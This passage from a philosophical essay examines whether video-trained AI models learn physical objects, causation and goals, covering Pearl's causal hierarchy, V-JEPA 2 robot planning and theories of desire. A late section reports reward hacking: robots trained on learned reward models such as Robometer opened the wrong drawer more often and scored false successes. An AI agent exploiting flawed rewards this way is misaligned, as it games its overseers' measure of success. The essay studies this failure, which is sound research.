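Here T₀ is the time for very small swings, and θ is the largest angle of the swing in radians. When the smaller terms left out of this approximation are included, a lamp that takes 2.00 seconds for a tiny swing takes about 2.15 seconds when it swings out to 60°. The effect was almost invisible in the training videos, where the departure from a simple pendulum made up only 0.74% of the lamp's squared movement. Yet five of the six generators reproduced it when given two seconds of a swing to continue.

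Li and colleagues also halved, replaced or stopped the shaking partway through, in ways that matched no training video. The best generator, an adapted version of Wan 2.2, followed 60 of 63 such changes accurately, which would be hard to do by copying the nearest training clip.

Most of the generators failed when they received only one picture of a lamp held out at 60°. Hunyuan's lamp stayed frozen in the air, although the model produced a correct swing when given two seconds of motion. So a model can learn how something moves and still fail to predict from a single picture that it is about to move. This may explain part of the failure on the Flip Test, which used single pictures and included versions of both Wan and Hunyuan. The generators also missed brief impacts when Li and colleagues trained them on a rocking block, so they again had trouble with contact between solid objects.

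Earlier evidence suggested that video generators copy their training examples. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained generators from random weights on up to three million videos of simple shapes that moved by exact laws. For a ball moving at constant speed, the best generator had an average speed error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range, close to the measurement error of 0.010. Outside that range the error was 0.427, and using more videos or a larger network did not reduce it.

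The generator's mistakes look as if it copied motion or shape from the wrong training clip. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, it might reverse a slow ball's direction when given the start of the ball's path. After training on red balls and blue squares, it might turn a red square into a red ball. It therefore did not represent the square as an object with a fixed shape. More varied data did help with new combinations of familiar objects. The share of physically abnormal results fell from 67% to 10% as the training set grew from 600,000 to 6 million videos.

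These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. Kang and colleagues used small networks trained only on colored shapes and tested them far outside their training range. Li and colleagues started with large generators already trained on ordinary video, and most of their new cases differed only moderately from the training cases. For example, the lamps' effective lengths ranged from 0.81 to 1.51 meters in training and from 0.70 to 1.76 meters in the test. What generators learn from video therefore seems to extend some way beyond their training clips, but it may not hold as universally as a physical law does.

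A model can refer to physical objects even if it has learned about them from a narrow range of examples. A child who has only seen small, slow balls may be badly wrong about a fast one and still be thinking about a ball. But the narrow range makes the model's knowledge less useful and its behavior in unfamiliar conditions harder to predict.

### Whether prediction is only pattern continuation

An enactivist can accept all these results and deny that the models have learned anything about objects. On this view, a network that predicts the ball's return has learned only that one arrangement of light usually follows another, much like the system in the traffic-light example that predicts the colors perfectly. The survey *World Models* (2026) similarly describes generators as capturing "statistical regularities that correlate with physical behavior" without enforcing physical laws. It leaves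 open whether passive video is enough.

The word "pattern" in this objection is too broad. If it means a pattern in what is visible at the moment, the objection is false of V-JEPA on the simple tests, because it makes different predictions for the same screen depending on what went behind it. If it includes any regularity over time, the fact that the ball continues to exist is one of the patterns, and a network that has learned it has learned something about balls. Pezzulo and colleagues, who criticize passive AI, also describe the brain as a model that predicts its own sensory input, so being a predictor can't disqualify the network.

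Enactivists need to name something that learning to predict video leaves out, and solidity is a natural candidate. Models do worst when objects touch, block or support each other, which children learn about by pushing and stacking things. Garrido and colleagues raise the possibility that a system must interact with objects to learn how objects interact with each other. They also offer a more mundane explanation, that collisions are rare in the training videos. Training models on more footage of collisions would be a fair test of the two explanations.

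Infant research gives some reason to doubt that learning about physical objects requires handling them. Luo and colleagues cite studies in which infants only a few months old looked longer when a box that should have fallen stayed up, and others in which they expected solid objects not to pass through each other. Infants that young have done very little stacking. An enactivist can again reply that the infants' ancestors handled objects, but the claim is then about where the knowledge first came from, and a network that acquired the same knowledge from video would be a counterexample. No video-trained model in these studies is yet a convincing counterexample on solidity.

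## Whether watching can teach what acting would cause

Video-trained models may struggle with contact between objects because they have never pushed anything. Critics can draw a more general version of this worry from the theory of causal inference, and it applies to any system that only watches. Watching shows which events go together, but usually not what would happen if someone changed one of them. For example, a system can predict a traffic light's colors without knowing how anyone could change them.

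### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates them with medical examples:

| Level | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | P(y given x) | What does a symptom tell us about the disease? |
| Doing | P(y given do(x)) | If I take aspirin, will it cure my headache? |
| Imagining | P(y if x had happened, given what did happen) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

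The "do" marks an intervention, a change made to one variable from outside. A barometer shows why it matters. Suppose that air pressure is low on 30% of days, that storms follow on 80% of those days and 10% of the others, and that the needle always tracks the pressure. If you see a low needle, the pressure is low, so the chance of a storm is 80%. If you force the needle low every day, it no longer carries any information about the pressure, and storms come as often as they always did:

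P(storm given do(needle low)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

The third level concerns what would have happened on a particular day if something had been different. If the needle was low and a storm came, the storm would still have come had someone held the needle up, because the needle plays no part in making storms. No experiment could test this directly, since nobody can run the same day twice.

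Now imagine a sealed chamber with its own weather, in which the needle is a control. It sits low on 30% of days and sets the pressure, which brings storms at the same rates as before. A camera films the needle and the sky in both places:

| | Ordinary barometer | Needle that sets the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a low needle | 30% | 30% |
| Storms when the needle is low | 80% | 80% |
| Storms when the needle is high | 10% | 10% |
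| Storms when someone forces the needle low | 31% | 80% |

The films can show only the first three rows, which are the same for both places. More film won't help tell the places apart, and neither will the timing, because the needle falls before the storm in both.

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved that this problem is general. They describe a system by a set of equations, each of which sets one variable from some of the others and from hidden background factors. An intervention replaces one equation with a constant. Their causal hierarchy theorem implies that if you drew such a system at random from any smooth distribution, the facts at one level of Pearl's hierarchy would have zero probability of settling every question at the next.

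Observations alone never determine what acting would cause. For any system in which some variables depend on others, Bareinboim and colleagues can build a second one that produces identical observations, even though a single hidden factor sets every variable and none affects any other. Observations can also hide a real effect. In one of their examples, patients recover half the time whether or not they took a drug, so the drug looks useless. If everyone took it, 75% would recover, but the patients who happen to go without it include all those it would have helped.

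This is the strongest technical form of the enactivist worry, but it is not an argument about bodies. Astronomers have bodies and still cannot move a planet, yet they are confident about what would happen if something did, because they assume, for example, that planets obey the same laws as objects people can throw. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem does not make causal inference from observations impossible, and *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that researchers overcome the barrier by ruling out some of the possible systems in advance. A network that learns from observation therefore needs such assumptions too, and they may come from its design. The theorem also concerns knowledge of effects, not reference, since someone who wrongly believes that barometers cause storms is still thinking about barometers.

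### Other people's interventions on film

Weather records contain no interventions, but video contains many, because people in videos push, pour, drop and cut things. Suppose that a child pushes the barometer needle down on a tenth of days, chosen without regard to the weather. If the film shows the child's hand, a viewer can pick out those days, find that storms followed on 31% of them, and so learn the effect of an intervention without making one. If the hand is out of frame, the viewer can only average over all the days with a low needle, and finds storms on 67% of them. That figure is neither the storm rate when the child pushes the needle down nor the rate when it falls on its own.

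The child's pushes are informative because nothing that affects the weather affects them. People usually have reasons for what they do, and their reasons can mislead a viewer. Say half of all cups are full. People carry 90% of the full ones slowly and only 10% of the empty ones. A full cup spills 10% of the time when someone carries it slowly and 50% of the time when they hurry, and an empty cup never spills. If the film doesn't show which cups are full, it gives the wrong impression:

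| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Spills on film | 9% | 5% |
| Spills if everyone had to carry every cup at this pace | 5% | 25% |

On film, carrying a cup slowly looks riskier, because it is mostly full cups that people carry slowly. Fullness is a hidden cause of both the carrier's choice and the outcome. If the camera can see into the cups, the viewer can compare full cups with full cups and empty with empty, and then average over how common each kind is:

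P(spill given do(slow)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05

A viewer can therefore learn the effects of filmed actions when the film shows everything that influenced both the choice and the result, or when the choice was as good as random. The film must also show people making different choices. If nobody ever hurried with a full cup, the viewer couldn't compare hurrying with not hurrying.

The error can be large. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, survival is 43 percentage points higher among patients who took a drug than among those who did not. Yet if everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The doctors were good at choosing whom to treat, and the data don't include what they based their choices on.

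How much this matters for physical knowledge depends on what the camera misses. When a hand sweeps a cup off a table, the cup falls whatever the person's reasons were, and almost everything relevant is in view. But people also adjust their grip to a cup's weight, heat and slipperiness, which they can feel and the camera can't record. Critics have a stronger case here, but it supports recording touch as well as sight and doesn't yet show that the learner must do the touching.

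### Learning to experiment from a record of experiments

Pearl took his hierarchy to mean that a system trained only on data stays at the level of seeing, whatever its training objective. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave an early reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*: "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." The results of an experiment are still experimental data, even if you only read about the experiment.

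Lampinen and colleagues tested the idea with five variables, A to E, connected by causal links that changed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and recorded what happened to the rest. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best variable to change. A network learned only to imitate the expert's recorded actions. In all its training episodes, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act for itself in new episodes where D was the main influence on E. It experimented, found the link and used it to get close to the best possible results. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had earlier given the highest value or following the correlations.

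The network had learned a procedure for finding out whether D affects E. It had not memorized the answer, since D never affected E in training. The procedure works only if the system can act when using it, so it would not help a model that only ever watches. Follow-up tests confirmed that watching was not enough when the network used the procedure.

Lampinen and colleagues also gave a language model, Chinchilla, four written examples of experiments on objects that differed in color, shape and texture. In the examples, only two of these features determined the reward. The model could then work out by experiment that the third feature determined the reward in a new case, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

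These were favorable conditions. The networks received an exact record of every action, which a film doesn't provide, and there were only a few variables. The expert tried them in a fixed order from a random starting point, so no hidden cause could have influenced its experiments. Lampinen and colleagues expected systems with some active training to be more robust, and they did not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning.

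### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The better its decisions, the more accurate the model, and if its decisions are optimal, the model is exact.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Take a sailor who sees only the barometer needle and stays in port if a storm is more likely than not. Tell the sailor that there is a chance q that a prankster has jammed the needle low today, whatever the weather. When the needle is low, the chance of a storm is

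(0.24 + 0.07q) / (0.3 + 0.7q)

The chance of bad weather is 80% when q, the probability of the prank, is 0. It falls to 50% when q is about 0.32 and to 31% when q is 1. A sailor who understands barometers will therefore go to sea once q passes 0.32, while one who thinks the needle controls the weather will stay in port however likely the prank is. You could find the switching point by asking the sailor about many values of q, then calculate the 31% from it without asking about causes. Richens and Everitt do this for every variable that affects the outcome.

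Their theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as the sailor's choice, which doesn't affect the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that pursue goals over several steps. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that can't observe everything.

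These theorems don't depend on how the agent learned. If a system trained on video made good decisions under enough changes, it would have causal knowledge, even if it had only ever watched. But the theorems don't show that a system trained on video will be robust. Richens and Everitt note that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data fails to determine, so the problem with the two barometers applies here too. Current video models also do poorly on realistic scenes and on collisions, so they are not robust enough for the theorems to apply to them.

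### Inferring the action from two frames

Most video comes without any record of what the people in it did with their muscles. A latent-action model tries to fill in the missing record. Its encoder receives two neighboring frames and outputs a short vector z. Its decoder receives the first frame and z, and has to reproduce the second frame:

z = E(frame 1, frame 2)

predicted frame 2 = D(frame 1, z)

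z has to be short, or the encoder could copy the second frame into it. Training often also penalizes z for carrying too much information. With these limits, z should hold only what can't be predicted from the first frame. In a video of someone reaching for a cup, this is mostly how the hand moved. Developers can then train a world model, which predicts how the state of the world will change, to predict the next frames given z. Later, they use a small amount of robot data to learn which commands correspond to which values of z.

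*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems of this kind. Genie learned from unlabeled internet video and lets a user act, frame by frame, in the environments it generates. LAPA learned a set of latent actions from video and needed only a little labeled data to convert them to robot movements. The method also gives a common format to bodies that take different commands, such as a human hand and a metal gripper. According to *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (2026), the usual alternative is to train a separate encoder for each body.

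But nothing in this training separates what the hand did from whatever else changed. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*, examined DreamDojo, a world model trained on human video in this way and then adapted to robots. When its encoder received the same frame twice, z should have been close to zero, but it wasn't. Small shifts of the image, like those from a moving camera, also changed z a good deal. Clips from the same scene tended to have similar z values even when they showed different actions.

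Wei and colleagues then intervened on the adapted model. They kept the opening frame fixed and set the robot's action to zero, so the robot in the predicted video should have stayed still, but it kept moving. DreamDojo had evidently learned in part how such videos usually continue, whatever the command. This is the barometer mistake in a modern robot model. As Wang and colleagues put it, "Controllability is intervention fidelity, not conditioning." A model can receive an action as input and still not predict what the action would cause.

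Much of the fault came from the training objective. Wei and colleagues retrained the encoder so that errors on the hand, the robot and the objects they handled counted for more than errors in the background. They also rewarded similar values of z for similar actions in different scenes, and penalized any z far from zero for a repeated frame. These changes cut the error in following robot actions by 35% for the smaller version of DreamDojo and 30% for the larger. The new encoder needed no robot actions, though it did use rough labels such as "pour" and "open". Better passive training therefore fixed part of a causal error, but it can't fix all such errors, because even a perfect z records only what the person did. If the film doesn't show why people carry some cups slowly, z can't supply the reason.

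### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

The clearest practical test of learning by watching is Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. Like the original V-JEPA, it learned by predicting hidden parts of clips. Assran and colleagues accept that after this stage its predictions don't directly account for what an agent's actions would cause.

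They then froze the video encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of robot video. The clips showed a tabletop Franka arm, a common research robot, operated remotely by a person. Each frame came with seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it was open. The action between two frames was the change in these numbers. The predictor received the encoded frames, the arm's state and the actions so far, and learned to predict the encoding of the next frame. It received no labels for the task the operator was attempting or whether the attempt succeeded.

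To use the system, someone gives it a picture of the finished job, such as the cup in its new place. It then searches for the action a that minimizes

‖ P(a, current state) − E(goal picture) ‖

where P gives the predicted encoding after the action and E the encoding of the goal. The search starts with 800 random candidates, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, and samples new candidates around them. After ten rounds the arm makes the best move, of at most about 13 cm, and the camera takes a new picture. Then the search starts again. Each move takes about 16 seconds to plan.

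Assran and colleagues tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model that its developers had trained on over a million recorded robot movements. Assran and colleagues trained Octo further on the full collection from which the 62 hours came.

| | V-JEPA 2 with robot data | Octo |
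|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so small differences mean little, but the gap between V-JEPA 2 and Octo is large on most tasks. That gap doesn't isolate what video contributes, because Octo imitates operators while V-JEPA 2 plans. Video alone is not enough either. The video generator Cosmos was trained on 20 million hours of video and then on the same robot collection, but it never successfully picked up and placed an object. It also took four minutes to plan each move.

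The system needed a good deal of help. For the pick-and-place tasks, it received three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. It was also sensitive to camera position. If the robot's base is out of view, the picture doesn't show which way is "forward" for the arm, and the predictions go wrong. O'Regan and Noë's engineers could recover from a scrambled control cable by moving each lever to see what it did. This way of learning, which the enactivists describe, is missing from V-JEPA 2. Its planner only chooses moves predicted to bring the arm closer to the goal, so it never makes a move just to test its effect. Assran and colleagues instead moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked.

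### How much action data robots need

By 2026, a model already trained on one robot could adapt to another with only minutes of action data. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a large video generator on about 500 hours of robot data to predict the coming video and the robot's actions together. In effect, their model, DreamZero, generates a video of the task going well and the movements that would produce it. After training on 30 minutes of unstructured play data from a robot with a different body, it could control that robot and still follow instructions for new tasks.

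Ye and colleagues also gave DreamZero video with no action records. Twelve minutes of people performing tasks, or 20 minutes of another robot performing them, produced a relative improvement of more than 42% on tasks it had not trained on. So once a model has learned what its own commands do, it can learn a good deal more just from watching.

*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) compares two versions of a model pretrained on first-person video of people using their hands. One version also received records of how the hands moved, in a form matched to the robot's controls. Video alone reduced the amount of robot data needed compared with π0.5, an existing robot model. Adding the hand movements helped more at every amount of robot data, and most of all when robot data was scarcest. In a separate test on real robots, leaving out the earlier training on other robots' data lowered the full model's score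 only from 87.5 to 84.9, while leaving out the human footage lowered it to 69.4. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) uses only human video before the final adaptation. Its model receives one person's demonstration of a task and has to predict another person's demonstration in a different setting.

Training-data totals are hard to compare across systems. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) lists 44,711 hours of human video for DreamDojo and about 16,000 hours of robot data for LingBot-VA, but according to the paper, the data and training differ too much for the ratios to measure efficiency.

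Still, all these robots needed some action data, a fact that critics and their opponents can both cite as support. V-JEPA 2's robot data came to less than 0.01% of the hours of video. That small share doesn't show that the system learned nearly everything from watching, because the amount of data is a poor guide to its importance. Ten days of pushing the needle down would be enough to tell an ordinary barometer from one that controls the weather, with about a 95% chance of being right, but a million days of watching would not be enough. If critics are right that interventions supply a different kind of information, we would expect robots to need only a small amount of action data.

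V-JEPA 2 learned from the action data how commands to one type of robot arm change the view. Internet video couldn't have taught it this because the videos don't come with those commands. A person new to a crane also needs some practice with the controls, but that doesn't mean they knew nothing about loads and ropes beforehand. The robot data also showed the gripper touching and lifting things, so some of what V-JEPA 2 knows about contact may come from that data, and the success rates can't show how much.

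The critics' claim is false if it means that the learner itself must act. People operated the arm in all 62 hours of recordings, and the robots in the two laboratories contributed no training data. V-JEPA 2 needed records of interventions, but its training was entirely passive. If two copies of a network start with the same weights and train on the same records in the same order, they end up with the same weights, regardless of who moved the arm. Acting can therefore improve a network's learning only by changing which records it gets. That may be a large advantage, because a robot that keeps knocking over cups collects data about that mistake, while a skilled operator's recordings contain few examples of it.

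## Whether a system that has never acted can have goals about physical objects

Someone who notices a cup on a shelf has a belief about the cup but may not want anything to happen to it. A model could likewise have internal states about cups and no goals about them. According to the argument from embodiment, AI systems can't pursue goals about physical things, so showing that their states refer to cups would answer only part of the argument. V-JEPA 2 moved real cups to match a goal picture, but a person supplied the picture, so it isn't obvious that the network trained on video wanted anything.

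### Believing and wanting

An example that goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe shows how wanting differs from believing. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and lists what he puts in his basket. Both lists include a cup. If the basket holds a bowl instead, the shopper should change the basket's contents, but the detective should change his list. Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in direction of fit, meaning that a belief should change to match the world, while the world should change to match a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) compares beliefs to declarative sentences and desires to imperative ones, but notes that philosophers still disagree about what the comparison literally means.

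The word "cup" refers to the same kind of thing on both lists. One of them is a shopping list because of what happens when it doesn't match the basket. So a theory of reference isn't enough to determine whether a system wants anything.

According to *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017), most philosophers since Hume have assumed that to desire something is to be inclined to bring it about. In the more careful version, you desire something if you are disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about. The condition about belief excludes mere tics, since a person with a stutter is disposed to stutter but doesn't want to. If this theory is right, a system with no disposition to act wants nothing, however well it perceives. Enactivists could then be wrong about perception and still be right that a purely passive model has no goals.

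### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined creatures that want things but cannot act. The Weather Watchers are intelligent beings who are rooted to the ground and fascinated by the local weather. They have sensations, emotions and beliefs about a world in space, but no capacity for behavior. They can't even deliberately start a train of thought, and they know they can't change the weather. Yet it seems that one of them could hope for snow and be disappointed by rain. Strawson concludes that it desires snow without being disposed to do anything about it. He thinks desire is more closely connected to pleasure than to action, and that wanting snow is being disposed to feel pleased when it seems to be snowing and displeased when it doesn't.

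People also want things they can do nothing about. *Whimsical Desires* (Milligan, 2007) describes someone who hopes, for a friend's sake, that the friend's theory about a substance on a distant planet is true. No action could make the theory true, but the hope may still be sincere.

One objection is that the Watchers would act if they could, so they are disposed to act, much as a paralyzed person is. Strawson replies that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning something into an agent. Otherwise, as Milligan puts it, a pile of the chemicals in his body would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, because it would do so if someone arranged it into him. Unlike a paralyzed person, the Watchers were never agents. Strawson also distinguishes having a disposition to act from being disposed to acquire one. Milligan notes that some commentators treat this distinction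 as a quibble, and cites Smith's *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998). Milligan disagrees with them. He points out that nobody would describe Gandhi as disposed to murder, even though Gandhi might have killed people if he had come to believe that killing was desirable.

Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's book, make a different objection. They imagine Wendy, a Watcher who longs for snow and dislikes rain. It is impossible for Wendy to choose what she imagines, but if she could, and thought that imagining a kind of weather would bring it about, she would imagine snow and not rain. This difference depends on what her mind is like now, so Döring and Eker conclude that she has a disposition to act that she can never exercise. They still deny that she desires snow. On their view, you can't desire something if you think that nothing you could do in any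 possible situation would help to bring it about. Wendy thinks this about snow, so she only wishes for it.

Most of what matters for AI holds even if this objection is right. If Wendy came to believe, wrongly, that she could make it snow by concentrating hard, her wish could become a desire, but it would still be for snow. She didn't need to act for her attitude to be about snow rather than rain. Enactivists can reject the story earlier, because they doubt that a creature that had never moved could perceive weather at all. The Watchers are therefore no evidence about whether a creature can perceive without acting, but they help to show that if it can, it can also have an attitude that calls for the world to be a certain way.

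Strawson's own view would still exclude any machine that can't feel pleasure. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that wanting doesn't require a disposition to act, but thinks it doesn't require pleasure either. He imagines Disaffected Weather Watchers, who have lost all feeling but still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them. For him, to want something is to have an attitude you could express by saying "Let it be the case that…". On this view, a cleaner can want to empty your bin without expecting to enjoy it. Roughley does require a capacity for belief, because setting a standard for how things are to be requires some conception of things being that way.

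Carruthers (2025), in *Pleasure and Desire*, also separates desires that involve feeling from goal states, which he thinks many philosophers confuse with them. If he is right, a machine without feelings would lack such desires but might still have goals, and the argument about risk concerns goals. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the view that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, and the argument from pleasure is one of the objections they answer.

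A video-trained model differs from a Weather Watcher, however, because it has no preference for snow over rain, as long as it predicts both equally well. If it predicts snow and rain comes, training changes the model, so its predictions are like the detective's list, which is corrected to match what happens. Limbs alone wouldn't give the model a preference. It would also need something that works like the shopping list, which the world is supposed to match.

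### What could set the standard

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske looked to learning for the source of such standards. Suppose a hungry rat presses a bar, gets food and then presses the bar more often. On Dretske's account, the rat's hunger is a desire for food because, while the rat is hungry, getting food strengthens whatever behavior led to it. What a desire is for therefore depends on what reinforces behavior, much as reference, on the selection view, depends on what training or evolution kept. A system that had never acted would have no behavior to reinforce.

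Timothy Schroeder developed Dretske's idea into a full theory of desire that doesn't require behavior. On this theory, an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning, which Schroeder identifies in people with the brain's dopamine system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a creature could then desire sunny days even if it could neither move nor feel anything, which many people find hard to accept. But the theory doesn't imply that every network that learns has desires. Training corrects a video model's prediction errors in the same way whether the video shows sun or rain, so no representation of sunny days functions as a reward.

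Dretske's account also has the distality problem. Rats will work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no food value. So when a rat presses a lever for food, the reinforcer could be the food, its sweetness or a pattern of activity in the nerves of the tongue.

Enactivists would add that reinforcement isn't enough to give a system goals of its own. On the argument from life, the system must have something to lose, as the rat does if it finds no food.

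### A sentence as a reward

These theories have different implications for a system that engineers have built. Reinforcement learning requires a reward function, a rule that scores each situation, and it is hard to write one for something like kneeling. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used scores from CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, to try to teach a simulated humanoid robot poses described in a single sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

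At each step, the simulator draws a picture of the humanoid. The reward is the cosine of the angle between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the sentence:

R(s) = L(sentence) · I(picture of s) / ( ‖L(sentence)‖ ‖I(picture of s)‖ )

Here s is the state of the simulated world, and L and I are CLIP's language and image networks. To see how this works, suppose that vectors had only two numbers and that the sentence's vector was (0.6, 0.8). With invented vectors of length 1 for three pictures, the reward is the sum of the products:

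| Picture | Vector | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Crouching | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 |
| Kneeling | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |

The learning agent, the part of the system that moves the humanoid, tries movements and gradually changes its behavior to collect more reward. Crouching earns more reward than standing, so the agent can learn to kneel in stages.

When developers trained CLIP, a mismatch between a picture and its caption changed CLIP. In this experiment CLIP stays fixed, and a mismatch between the picture and the sentence changes how the humanoid moves. The comparison is the same, but its direction of fit has reversed. A representation learned only by matching pictures with words can therefore serve as a standard that the world is changed to meet, if it belongs to a larger system that acts to reduce the mismatch.

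The method worked for most of the eight poses. A person watched 100 attempts at each pose and counted an attempt as successful if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it. Kneeling, standing up, raising the arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position succeeded 100% of the time. Putting the hands on the hips succeeded 64% of the time, and crossing the arms and standing on one leg never succeeded. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the humanoid's round feet make it hard or impossible to balance on one leg, and that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing.

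The humanoid never learned to kneel with any of three smaller versions of CLIP, but it always did with the largest. The simulation's appearance also mattered. Kneeling succeeded 36% of the time with the simulator's original colors and camera, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% when the researchers also moved the camera. New textures don't change the humanoid's body or what counts as kneeling, so the reward depended on appearance. But people also find it harder to recognize a pose in a strange picture, so this doesn't show that CLIP's states are about textures.

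Rocamonde and colleagues recommended independent monitoring of agents trained this way. They left it to later research to determine how reliable such rewards remain when an agent learns to maximize them.

### When the picture looks right and the task is not done

Later research has found that AI models often misjudge whether a robot has completed its task. In one example from *RoboReward* (2026), a robot has to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel, but in the last frame it is still holding the monkey above the towel. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's robotics model, gave this attempt 5 out of 5. It gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

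False positives matter more when a robot learns from the scores than when a person is only watching recordings, because trial and error tends to find whatever scores well. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent learning to assemble a nut whose predicted reward rose during training, though it never completed the task. According to *SOLE-R1* (2026), general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini fail mainly in this way when they supply rewards. A common error is to give partial credit when objects are close together or lined up but the robot hasn't finished the task. A stricter standard for success helps somewhat. *VLAW* (2026) reports fewer false positives when a video counts as a success only if the reward model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8.

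A robot may become more successful during training while its reward also trains it to do something else. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores video frames against an instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures, in which the arm opened the upper drawer further, rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's record of the middle drawer, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

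Luo and colleagues explain why both can rise together. In theory, if training also keeps the new behavior close to the old, it multiplies the frequency of each outcome by exp(r/β), where r is the outcome's score and β sets how strongly training holds the behavior back. The frequencies are then scaled to add up to 100%. The starting frequencies below are close to those in the experiment. The scores, and a β of 0.5, are invented:

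| Outcome | Before training | Score | exp(r/0.5) | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17% | 0.60 | 3.32 | 28% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 14% | 0.55 | 3.00 | 21% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 51% |

In this example, opening the wrong drawer scores lower than success but still becomes more common, because it scores much higher than the other failures, which make up most attempts. Those other failures also make Robometer look more accurate than it is. A random success scored above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time.

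The effect carried over to a real Franka arm, which used the controllers from the simulation without further training. Each row comes from 120 trials:

| Source of reward | Middle drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting controller) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's own record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with re-rendered frames | 18.3% | 10.8% |

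For the last row, Luo and colleagues redrew each attempt with every object the instruction didn't name back in its original place, then had Robometer score the new pictures. Robometer no longer scored opening the upper drawer as progress. The repair changed only the pictures Robometer scored, without giving it any new training or experience of drawers.

The drawer and monkey failures are of different kinds. The Franka arm did open a drawer, rather than only appearing to, but Robometer's scores were too coarse to distinguish one drawer from another. The monkey only looked as if it was on the towel, and a second camera at table height would probably have shown the gap between them.

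### Who has the goal and what it is about

On the dispositional theory, the best candidate for having the goal of kneeling is CLIP and the agent together, since together they tended to move the humanoid's body toward kneeling. It is hard to attribute the goal to CLIP alone, because it would also have scored the same pictures against "a humanoid robot standing", and it does nothing to raise a low score. The agent by itself had no target during training either.

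After training, engineers can remove CLIP, and the agent can still make the humanoid kneel. Under the dispositional theory, the goal may then belong to the agent alone, but only if the agent does more than repeat a fixed series of movements. Researchers could test this by pushing the humanoid over or making one of its legs heavier. If the agent found a new way to make it kneel, its behavior would be more like pursuing a goal.

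Schroeder's theory gives nearly the opposite result. While CLIP was supplying rewards, a representation of kneeling drove the learning, so the two networks together arguably wanted the humanoid to kneel. The representation and the learning were in separate networks, but brains also divide this work between areas. Once CLIP is removed, nothing rewards kneeling, so the desire ends, although the humanoid keeps kneeling. An enactivist would say that the goal belonged to the people who wrote the sentence and never to either network.

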